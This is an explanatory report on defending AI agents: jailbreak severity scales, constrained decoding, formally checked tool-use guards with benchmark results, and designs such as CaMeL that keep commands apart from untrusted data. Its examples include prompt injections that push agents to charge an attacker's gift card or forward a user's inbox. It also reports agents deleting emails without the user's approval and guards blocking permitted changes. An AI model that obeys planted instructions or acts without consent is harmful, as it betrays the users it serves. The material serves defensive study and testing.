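Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate software vulnerabilities for two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what that experience could teach people who want to score jailbreaks. A common scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the bypass was.

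Anthropic published a draft of such a scale in July 2026, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The highest score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if misused.
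- Breadth measures how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed one exceptionally dangerous vulnerability or if the developer has no quick remedy. If capability gain is zero, scoring ends and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

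Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the level would have been well above zero. If a model found it today, the level would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the attacker gains much less in the second.

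On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would presumably also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same work. The technique's simplicity and the press coverage describing it wouldn't change that rating. But if a reviewer concluded that the technique also worked on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find, capability gain would no longer be zero and the other scores would count. The scale therefore makes the June dispute easier to state but doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to decide which tests to run, and a developer rating its own model has a motive to stop testing once the results are reassuring.

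The moving baseline also makes the rating of a Fable 5 jailbreak depend partly on how well other companies protect their models. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers would gain less from jailbreaking Fable 5, and the same jailbreak would get a lower rating. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry its own fixes.

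Another problem is that Anthropic's first outline of the scale gives a jailbreak that needs many retries a low score for ease of weaponization. Retries are laborious for a person, but an attacking program can easily make hundreds, as Nasr and colleagues did against the published defences. A jailbreak that rarely works might deserve a higher score once somebody has automated it.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four factors, each rated from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood.

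| Factor | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

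The ratings combine into a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and limits how low or high the grade can be. A jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, and developers should deal with it through their usual policies and security practices. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

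Both scales rate a jailbreaking technique, whereas Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, according to Kumari. A jailbroken chatbot without tools can only produce text, but the same technique might let an attacker steal customer records from an agent that has access to them. None of the four factors in either scale measures what the jailbroken model is allowed to access.

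## State machines that restrict which words a model can output

The classifiers around Fable 5 check whether text should be blocked. A state machine can act earlier, while the model is producing its answer, by ruling out every next token that would break a required format. Developers use this technique, called constrained decoding, mainly so that other software can read a model's output. It also matters for security because it can limit the model to a short list of answers, whatever an attacker writes.

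### Removing tokens one step at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program then picks one token, often at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a mask before the pick. In the definition in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), the mask sets the score of every token that the format forbids to −∞, which makes its probability exactly zero. The program then scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1:

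p′(w) = p(w) / (sum of p(v) over all allowed tokens v)

In version B of the refund assistant, for example, a model reads the customer's story and decides whether the order qualifies. Suppose its vocabulary has only five tokens, the only legal replies are "approve" and "deny", and the model produces the invented probabilities below.

| Token | Probability before the mask | Legal? | Probability after the mask |
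|---|---|---|---|
| unclear | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| approve | 0.20 | Yes | 0.67 |
| sorry | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| deny | 0.10 | Yes | 0.33 |
| the | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The two legal tokens have a total probability of 0.30, so "approve" ends up with 0.20/0.30, or about 67%. Once the program picks a token, the machine moves to a state where the only legal continuation is to end the reply.

In longer formats, the legal tokens change as the text grows. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) describes a loop that builds a mask from the machine's current state, applies it to the scores, and feeds the chosen token back to the machine to update the state. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives an example in which the output must be a decimal number and the vocabulary is "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only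 "A" is illegal. If the program picks ".2", a second decimal point would break the format, so only "42" and "1" remain legal.

### Making the masks fast and correct

Researchers were masking tokens by 2019, but working out the masks was slow. *GRID* (2026), which applies the technique to database queries, describes the naive method as rereading the whole text so far for every candidate token at every step. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had 50,257 tokens to check. Willard and Louf instead compute in advance which tokens are legal in each state, so the program only looks up the current state. They released this method in a free software library called Outlines, which OpenAI later named among the inspirations for its own version.

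Tokens also don't line up with the parts of a format. A single token might contain the end of a variable's name, an equals sign and an opening quotation mark. Koo and colleagues at Google DeepMind solve this by building one machine that turns tokens into characters and joining it to another that checks the characters. They prove that the combined machine accepts only token sequences that spell legal text. Their system also prepares a format about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's.

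A finite-state machine cannot keep track of an unlimited number of nested brackets because it has a limited number of states. A pushdown automaton can, because it adds a stack, a list that grows with each opening bracket and shrinks with each closing one. OpenAI uses grammars of this more powerful kind, so its system is not strictly a finite-state machine, but its rules are just as fixed.

### What the guarantee covers

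Commercial versions mostly work with JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. The developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model trained to follow schemas got 93% of outputs right in a test on complicated schemas, and 100% when constrained decoding was added.

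That test did not include an attacker, but the result should hold against one too. An attacker's text can change the model's scores, but the program sets the score of any illegal token to −∞. This makes constrained decoding one of the clearest cases where a rule in code works better than an instruction. The chip company Cerebras offers both through a single setting for the models it hosts. In strict mode the program enforces the schema. Otherwise the schema is only a hint, and the model may add fields that aren't in it.

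Ordinary code can provide similar protection without a mask by rejecting malformed replies after the model writes them. In the photonics assistant of Bhavsar and colleagues, the prompt specifies a fixed reply format, and code retries if the model departs from it. Either method keeps an unknown label from reaching the state machine. The main advantage of the mask is that it avoids retries, which an attacker could otherwise provoke to slow the system down.

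The guarantee applies only to completed outputs. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. Willard and Louf's number format sets no maximum length, so a model could in principle keep adding digits until the program stops it.

Another, less obvious exception is that Claude may return a listed value with different capitalisation and no error message, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Suppose a shop's two labels are "Approve refund" and "Deny refund", and its code pays unless the reply is exactly "Deny refund". The reply "Deny Refund" would then trigger a payment. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when comparing values. It would also be safer to pay only on a recognised approval and treat everything else as a denial.

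In Anthropic's version, a schema for the reply does not restrict tool calls, which have a separate strict mode, so developers can easily overestimate how much of a system the schema covers. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests reserving strict mode for the critical ones if the schemas become too complex. An assistant whose final reply follows its schema may therefore still call tools outside strict mode with malformed inputs.

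Limits on numbers are another gap. Anthropic's version returns an error if a schema contains a maximum value. Google's *Structured outputs* lists maximum values as supported, but says the model ignores unsupported schema features. A shop that wants to cap refunds at the order total should therefore put the cap in its payment code, where it works with any model.

### A legal answer can be wrong

In the five-token example, the model's most likely reply was "unclear", but the mask blocked that reply and made approval the likely result. If the program always picked the most likely legal token, it would approve every time. The obvious remedy is a third legal value that sends the case to a member of staff. Customers with ambiguous claims would then wait longer, and staff would have to read those claims.

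The mask also leaves the ratio between the legal answers unchanged, so "approve" is still twice as likely as "deny". If a customer's invented story raised "approve" to 0.45 and lowered "deny" to 0.05 before the mask, the chance of approval after it would rise to 90%. The attacker only has to influence the choice between two legal words, and constrained decoding doesn't prevent that.

The masking itself can even cause errors. The model's probabilities at each step reflect what it would write without the mask. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) points out that a model may therefore pick a permitted token because that token begins some other text. Suppose "approve" consists of the tokens "app" and "rove". A model that would otherwise have written "apparently not eligible" might begin with "app", which is permitted, and then have to continue with "rove". Anthropic's system adds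 an explanation of the required format to the prompt, which probably makes such errors rarer. Because that explanation is an instruction, the quality of the answer still depends partly on the prompt, even though its format is guaranteed.

Willard and Louf's own demonstration produced a factual error. They asked a version of GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth and required a four-digit year beginning with 19. Without the constraint, the model gave a rambling answer about 1895 and a place near Paris. With it, the model answered 1952, which has the right form but is 24 years too late. Current models would get this right, but Google still warns developers that syntactically correct output can contain wrong values, and tells them to check the output in their own code.

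### Closed lists and open text

How much an attacker can do with a legal output depends on the kinds of field in the schema.

| Kind of field | What the format guarantees | What an attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | One of the listed values | The wrong value |
| Date or number | A well-formed date or number | A false date or amount |
| Text copied from a source | An exact quotation | A misleading or malicious quotation |
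| Open text | A correctly marked piece of text | Almost any content |

Restricting the model to a closed list of outputs is the safest option, and its worst case is easy to work out. If a model handling refund requests can output only "approve" or "deny", the worst result is an undeserved refund or an unjust refusal. The model can't insult the customer or promise her a free product. An attacker who can influence and see the answers can still learn a little from each one, and fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to convey a four-digit PIN.

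A closed list would also fix a weakness of NeMo Guardrails, which by default lets the model invent a label that no rule covers. Constrained decoding would force the model to choose one of the bank's own intents. But the model could still label a political question as one about savings, and the list would need a value such as "other" for questions that match none of the intents.

To reduce invented content, Koo and colleagues' system can force a model to copy part of a given text, such as the user's message. If an attacker wrote that text, the model may copy out the attacker's instructions.

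These restrictions are weakest when the model writes open text. In an example from Google's guide, a model moderates messages. If a message is spam, the model picks one of four types from a closed list and explains its choice in its own words. The required format doesn't prevent that explanation from containing a false accusation, a dangerous recipe or an instruction copied from the spam.

This matters most when another model reads the field. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) recommends structured outputs for systems in which one agent's output becomes another's input. A prompt injection could pass from the spam into the reason field and then to the second agent without breaking the schema.

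OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends structured outputs between steps, such as closed lists, fixed schemas and required field names, which it says "eliminate freeform channels" through which attackers can smuggle instructions. This is true of closed lists but not of all schemas. A schema with a required "reason" field still has such a channel if the field accepts any text.

Developers can often leave out the open field. In the moderation example, the program could pass on only the type of spam and show the user a prepared sentence for each type, as the older therapy chatbot did with its replies. If staff need the reason to review decisions, the program can store it without giving it to another model. Summaries and letters are harder to restrict because they require open text.

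### Who controls the schema

The refund assistant's schema is part of the shop's code, and customers cannot change it. Other products let users supply their own schemas, for instance to extract data from documents into tables, so a user controls both the message and the rule that restricts the output. Companies that sell direct access to a model usually let their customers supply schemas too.

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that schemas under a user's control can weaken a model's safeguards. Constrained decoding still works as designed in such cases, because the output matches the schema, but that offers no protection when the attacker wrote the schema.

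The simplest defence is for the developer to write the schemas and keep them fixed, so that no part of a schema comes from a user's message or a document the model reads. Users who need different formats can choose from a list the developer has reviewed. If they only want different column names, ordinary code can rename the fields after the model has finished, so the new names never enter the schema.

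A platform that must accept users' schemas can review each one before using it. Code can limit a schema's size and features. These limits also protect the service from overload, because complicated schemas take a long time to compile. Anthropic says that each optional field roughly doubles part of the resulting grammar, and it allows at most 24 of them and stops compiling after 180 seconds. But these limits don't determine whether a schema is harmful. That usually takes a classifier or a language model, which brings back an interpretation step that an attacker can try to fool. The review should cover the schema and the user's message together, because the model's output depends on both.

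The remaining defence is to check the finished output, whatever its form and whoever wrote the schema. Deterministic code is enough for some fields, since it can look up whether an order number belongs to the logged-in customer and compare the refund with the price she paid. Open text needs a classifier or a human reader, and attackers have got past many classifiers. If the output is a request for an action, the program must also check whether that action is permitted, because a correctly formatted request to pay $149 may name the wrong account.

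## Tool-use policies written as state machines

Suppose a customer has ordered a small backpack and now wants the large one, which costs $20 more. She asks to pay the difference with a gift card. The agent can make the change with one tool call that names the order, the new item and the card. That call may match the tool's schema and still break the shop's rules.

The example follows the retail policy in τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Before the agent changes an item, it must identify the customer and check that the order is still pending. The new item must be another version of the same product and be in stock, and the gift card must cover the difference in price. The customer must see the details of the change and agree to it. The agent may change an order's items only once, so it must first ask whether the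 customer wants any other changes.

A guard can't verify these conditions from the tool call alone. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) splits the retail policy into 28 requirements and finds that each depends on the conversation, a database lookup, or both. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that a call can look identical whether or not the customer agreed to it, so a guard that sees only the call must be wrong in one of the two cases.

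Three systems from 2026 supply the missing information. LeanGuard collects it with ordinary code, while PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard have a language model read the conversation.

### How LeanGuard decides

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts a program between the agent and its tools. The agent makes an ordinary tool call, and the program intercepts it before it reaches the shop's database.

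The program then gathers evidence. A component called an adapter takes a snapshot of the database and works out the facts the rules need, such as the order's owner and status. The program also keeps a log of earlier events. The agent's claims and comments inside a tool's output don't count as evidence. In one example, a prompt injection gets the agent to try to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the change.

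To confirm, the customer approves the specific change on a screen that the agent doesn't control. Her approval works once, for that change only, and lapses if the relevant data changes before it's used. An attacker therefore can't use her approval of a $20 charge for a $200 one.

Next, the program applies the policy, which developers write in Lean, a programming language that also lets them prove theorems about their programs. A policy contains permits (p), requirements (r) and prohibitions (f), and a call goes ahead only under this condition:

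allow = (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and no errors

LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, and no prohibition applies. If a rule says that the order must not have shipped, and the shipping status is missing from the database, LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the call. A poorly written program might find no record of shipping and allow the change.

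Some rules test whether something was true at the previous event, at any earlier event, or continuously since a certain event. A rule that allows one change per order is in effect a state machine with two states, unchanged and changed. LeanGuard records the change before it runs the tool, so an agent that gets no reply from the database can't make the same change again. Such a record would also stop the refund assistant from refunding an order twice, if it were kept after the conversation ended.

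When LeanGuard denies a call, it can return the failed rules to the agent with a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation. The agent may then correct the call and try again. Sankar and colleagues also built a program that searches for a similar call and proves that the policy permits it. In a test on recorded denials, it found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 calls denied because of wrong values, typically in about two milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the alternative was to refund the original payment method. Agents never received these repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would help. Developers also still have to define which changes respect the customer's wishes.

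### What the proof covers

The main theorem is that LeanGuard allows a call only if the policy's formal meaning permits it, and that the tool runs only after LeanGuard has allowed the call. This holds for every policy and every history of events. Sankar and colleagues define the formal meaning separately from the program, in a logic for statements about the order of events, so the proof would fail if the program treated "at any earlier event" as "at the previous event". Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay tool calls.

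The proof doesn't show that the rules match the shop's written policy. It rules out forbidden changes by the agent only if the adapter reports the database correctly and every consequential tool call passes through LeanGuard. If the developer forgot to connect the voucher function, the agent could give away vouchers even though the theorem would still be true.

The proof also doesn't cover how a conversation is converted into a record of consent. A real shop could use a confirmation button, but the tests had no real customers, so a language model read the conversation and simulated the confirmation screen. It sometimes made mistakes, such as recording an approval without the customer's payment limit. In its handling of consent, the system that Sankar and colleagues tested was therefore closer to version B of the refund assistant than to version A.

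### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks each. For their guard, LeanGuard, they wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The models made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of 1,390 conversations without a guard, and none with LeanGuard.

That zero follows from the design, because the test counts the calls that LeanGuard's rules forbid and LeanGuard blocks exactly those. It confirms that the software works as intended, but it isn't an independent measure of safety. The comparison with two other guards has the same limitation because it also uses LeanGuard's rules. Forbidden calls took effect in 22 conversations with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model, and in 36 with Progent, which applies symbolic rules to tool calls. Chance could explain the difference between each of these numbers and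 28.

A judge model provided a less circular measure by comparing the agents' actions with the written policy. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a guard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its hints. The judge was also one of the five models tested, and it sometimes flagged permitted actions because it didn't have access to the evidence in the database.

Agents completed slightly fewer customer tasks with LeanGuard. They completed 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% when LeanGuard only denied calls, and 70.9% when it also gave reasons. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. Most of the drop was in retail, where the rate fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even when LeanGuard gave reasons.

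The second benchmark, DTap, contains attacks, some from the user and others through prompt injection. Sankar and colleagues ran 2,611 of its cases in seven domains.

| Measure | No guard, all domains | LeanGuard, all domains | No guard, telecom | LeanGuard, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks by the user | 57.9% | 5.9% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Success of prompt injections | 22.3% | 3.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
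| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

LeanGuard stopped most attacks, but it also stopped most of the useful work, because the agents had permission only to read data. In travel, finance and law, no attack by a user succeeded, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. In the medical domain, blocked patient registrations account for about half of the harmless cases that agents solved only without LeanGuard. The telecom result is much better because harmless tasks there rarely require changing data. A shop would have to allow some changes and refuse others, and this experiment provides little evidence of how well LeanGuard would protect it against attackers under those conditions.

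Attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard in 289 runs. None of these attacks changed the data, and in 158 of the runs the agent had no tool calls approved. The harm came from text, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. On customer-service and travel attacks that required only text, LeanGuard reduced the success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%.

### When a model judges the conditions

PolicyGuard uses a second language model as the guard. Whenever the agent tries to change data, PolicyGuard gives this model the written policy, a checklist for the tool, and the conversation with its tool results. The model then either passes the call or blocks it and returns a message to the agent listing what is missing. The guard stores no state between checks.

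In one experiment, Kang and colleagues hid the customer's and agent's messages from a version of the guard that had no checklist. None of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the guard had the messages. Without them, the guard had no record of whether the customer had agreed, so it couldn't distinguish legitimate changes from forbidden ones.

PolicyGuide is closer to a state machine. A language model turns each written policy into a graph in advance, and the retail graph has 104 nodes. One node might require the agent to check that an order is pending, and the next might require the customer's agreement. After each customer message, a verifier model starts from the saved position in the graph and judges whether each node's condition is met. It stops at the first unmet condition and tells the agent what to do next. Code saves the position and rejects nodes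 that don't exist, but the verifier decides whether to move on, as in version B of the refund assistant.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as a success only if the agent succeeded every time. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT 5.4.

| Domain | Tasks | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
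| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail differences could easily be chance, and so could PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks. The telecom result is much clearer. More than half of the telecom requirements prescribe an order of steps, such as finding a fault, telling the customer how to fix it and then checking that the fix worked, compared with only one of 28 in retail. PolicyGuard can't help with a missed troubleshooting step if the agent never tries to change data.

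To compare structure with instructions, Kang and colleagues also put the same graph into the agent's prompt and removed the verifier and the saved position. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the success rate was 25.0% without the graph, 32.5% with the graph in the prompt and 67.5% with the full PolicyGuide. On 40 retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt reduced the rate from 57.5% to 35.0%, while PolicyGuide raised it to 72.5%. A verifier given the written policy instead of the graph did much worse than PolicyGuide in both domains.

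This is good evidence that an agent follows a procedure more reliably when something outside it tracks the steps. These customers weren't trying to defeat the guard, so the result doesn't show how it would perform against attackers.

PolicyGuide also has a gap that an attacker could use. If the agent attempts an unauthorised change, the program blocks the first attempt but lets further ones through until the customer's next message. This is meant to let the agent recover from a mistake without getting stuck in a loop. When the researchers forced the agent to make ten more attempts in each of 13 recorded situations, all 130 went through. They describe the guard as advisory, which seems right, since an agent controlled by a prompt injection might simply repeat the call.

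### The backpack order under each guard

The three systems check similar conditions for the backpack, but they rely on different evidence.

| Condition | LeanGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is hers and still pending | Code reads the database | A model looks for a tool result that shows it | A model looks for a tool result that shows it |
| The gift card covers $20 | Code reads the balance | A model looks for a tool result that shows it | A model looks for a tool result that shows it |
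| She agreed to this change | Code looks for an unused approval of exactly this change | A model reads her messages | A model reads her messages |
| The agent repeats a forbidden call | Code checks it again | The call may go through until her next message | A model checks it again |

Suppose the order has already shipped, but the customer insists that it hasn't and that a supervisor has approved the change. LeanGuard's rule takes the status from the database, so her claims don't affect it. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard instruct their models to accept such facts only from tool results. The models will usually follow those instructions, but her messages are still in their input and could affect their decisions.

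The customer has more influence over facts that only she knows. The retail policy allows a cancellation if she no longer needs the order or placed it by mistake. Code can check that she gave one of these reasons, but not that it's true. She may also persuade the agent to promise her a discount. None of the three guards would stop this unless the agent tried to change the shop's data.

### Honest mistakes and hostile users

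Many of the failures in these tests involved no attacker. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that forget a safety rule during a long conversation. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy her inbox but get her approval before deleting anything. Much later, she asks it to continue, and it deletes emails without her approval.

Shen and colleagues tested whether models follow rules given earlier in a conversation, using 103 scenarios with cooperative users and no malicious text. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only far back in the conversation, compared with 1.0% when the latest request repeated it. The rate fell to zero when they added a model that retrieves old rules and a deterministic check on each action. Code suits this problem because it can apply a stored rule the same way however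 long the conversation gets. But a model still had to extract the rule and recognise when it applied, and a mistake at either step could leave the check with nothing to enforce.

Most of the calls LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench also look like agent errors. Of 1,702 stopped calls, 534 were attempts to use a tool that the agent's policy didn't cover, nearly all by telecom agents trying to operate the customer's own phone. The simulated customers sometimes ask for things the policy forbids. This is a fair test of whether the agent knows the rules, but a customer who accepts a refusal is much easier to deal with than one who keeps looking for a way around it.

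Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard against three kinds of deception, using 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse a change. The customer claimed that a supervisor had approved the request in the first, and claimed to have already completed the required checks in the second. The third was a prompt injection in database lookup results. The figures are the shares of tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four runs.

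| Attack | No guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 100% |
| False approval by a supervisor | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| False claim of earlier checks | 70.8% | 95.8% |
| Prompt injection in lookup results | 66.7% | 91.7% |

PolicyGuard helped against all three attacks. Each task is worth about four percentage points, so the differences between the attacks mean little. Under the prompt injection, a change to the data went through in 2 of 96 runs with PolicyGuard and 11 of 96 without it. Kang and colleagues examined the two failures and concluded that the injection hadn't directly caused either. They also acknowledge a weakness in the model's instructions, which tell it to trust tool results over customers' claims. A tool result may contain a prompt injection, and the instructions don't separate data fields from other text in the result. LeanGuard's rules use specific fields, so a comment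 elsewhere in the record doesn't affect them.

A tougher test used CRAFT, a set of 20 airline tasks in which persuasive customers make false claims to obtain forbidden changes. With four runs per task, the attacks succeeded in 16 of 80 runs (20.0%) without a guard, 10 (12.5%) with PolicyGuard and 7 (8.7%) with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide roughly halved the number of successful attacks, and its lead over PolicyGuard was only three runs. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuide prevented 91.3% of the attacks, but the agent resisted 80% without a guard.

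None of these results comes from an attacker who studied the guard and kept revising the attack, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve published defences. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide would probably do considerably worse against such an attacker, like version B of the refund assistant. An attacker facing LeanGuard would do better to look for a missing rule or an unguarded tool.

### Errors in the rules themselves

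Missing rules are a realistic worry. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard's model-generated airline checklist with the original policy. Of 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and 8 partly. It left out the rule that passengers can't change cabin class after flying any part of the trip. It also gave some frequent flyers three free bags instead of four.

PolicyGuard's model receives the original policy alongside the checklist, so it may catch such mistakes. Code that contained only the translated rules would repeat them every time, charging every affected passenger $50 for the fourth bag and allowing every forbidden change of cabin. A proof that the code applied its rules correctly would not reveal either problem. Access to the original policy also made PolicyGuard less strict. Without it, the guard blocked 60.1% of attempted changes instead of 44.1%, and the agent completed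 fewer of the tasks that required a change.

Sankar and colleagues reduced this risk by having people review and correct the rules that a model had drafted. But they also included two rules stricter than the written policy, and those two accounted for 164 of the stopped calls. Missing rules are harder to discover than overly strict ones, because customers complain about strict rules but have no reason to report a gap that benefits them.

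The written policy may also contain rules that no check on tool calls can enforce. For instance, the retail agent must not invent information or give subjective recommendations. LeanGuard covers only a policy's rules about tools, and even among those, its telecom rules didn't cover premature transfers to a human agent.

### Guards that block too much or respond too slowly

Rules in code can do worse than a model that reads the policy. Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which translates a policy into Python checks. Of the 26 airline tasks that required a change, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 in all four runs without a guard, 15 with PolicyGuard and only 5 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's checks don't have access to the conversation, and its fixed error messages often led the agent to retry without fixing the problem.

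Models can also apply rules too strictly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guard, PolicyGuard once blocked a change because the customer had agreed in a full sentence instead of with the single word "yes". In another case, it required the agent to offer travel insurance again after the customer had declined it. Without the guard, the agent completed both tasks in all four runs.

Asking a model also takes time and money. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard lengthened the average airline conversation from 32 to 45 seconds and added about one cent to its cost. PolicyGuide's verifier runs much more often and writes out its reasoning at each step, so conversations took more than five times as long and cost an extra $0.34 to $0.56 each. LeanGuard's rules need no model call, though using a model to interpret consent would add one.

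An attacker can make the delays much worse. Zhou and colleagues found that when several agents share a model-based guard, one malicious document can slow it down for all of them.

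## Keeping commands apart from untrusted data

PolicyGuard's model reads the shop's policy, the customer's claims and the results of database lookups as a single text, and any part of that text can affect its decision. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers found a reliable fix. Several recent agent designs imitate that fix by limiting how outside text can influence the agent's actions.

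### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, an attack made through website forms on databases that use the query language SQL. A parameterised query has a gap for the visitor's entry, and the database works out the query's structure before filling the gap. The entry therefore can't change that structure, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks.

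*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in computer security, in which structural fixes solved SQL injection and the similar problem of scripts smuggled into web pages, while detecting malicious input did not. But SQL's grammar lets a database tell where a command ends and a value begins, and English doesn't mark that boundary. "Forward this to Anna" is a command when the user types it but only information when it appears in an email the user wants summarised. The paper cites measurements showing that neither prompts nor further training reliably teaches current models to keep commands and information apart.

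Banning all outside instructions wouldn't work either, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Agents learn to use tools from documentation that other people wrote, and an agent summarising one bug report may have to follow a reference to another report.

The separation therefore has to come from outside the model, and the usual candidate is a reference monitor. Under the classic requirements from 1972, a monitor must be small enough to verify, which a language model clearly is not. Christodorescu and colleagues add that attackers can exploit even a 1% error rate.

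Checking every action is especially difficult when an agent operates a web browser, because the agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and the position of a click isn't enough to determine whether it pays a bill. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to the website.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed six design patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

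| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from predefined actions and doesn't read their results | Cause a wrong choice |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get a document misjudged |
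| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Corrupt the text or value that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the untrusted text | Corrupt values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model replies | Influence the step before the deletion |

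Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to a two-step plan, reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, before it reads any entries. A planted instruction in the calendar can't add a third step, but it can change what the email says.

Map-reduce works well for searches. For example, to collect a month's invoices, the program starts a separate model for each file, and that model can only answer whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

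These agents can't perform arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

### A planted instruction in CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues based CaMeL (2025) on two ways of separating planning from reading, the dual LLM and the program written in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains that CaMeL also adds labels because an attacker who can't change which tools the agent calls may still be able to change the data it passes to them.

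An invented example shows how the parts work together. Maria asks her assistant to send the March invoice to the address in the latest email about her audit. An attacker wrote that email, which gives his own address and includes an instruction to forward Maria's entire inbox to him.

The planning model receives Maria's request but not the email, and writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the latest email about the audit.
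2. Ask the reading model for the address in it.
3. Fetch the March invoice.
4. Send the invoice to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The email's label shows that it came from an outside sender, and the invoice's label shows that only Maria and her accountant may read it.

At the second step, the planted instruction may completely deceive the reading model, but that model has no tools, and the interpreter only stores its answer as the address. The program contains no step that forwards the inbox, so that part of the attack fails.

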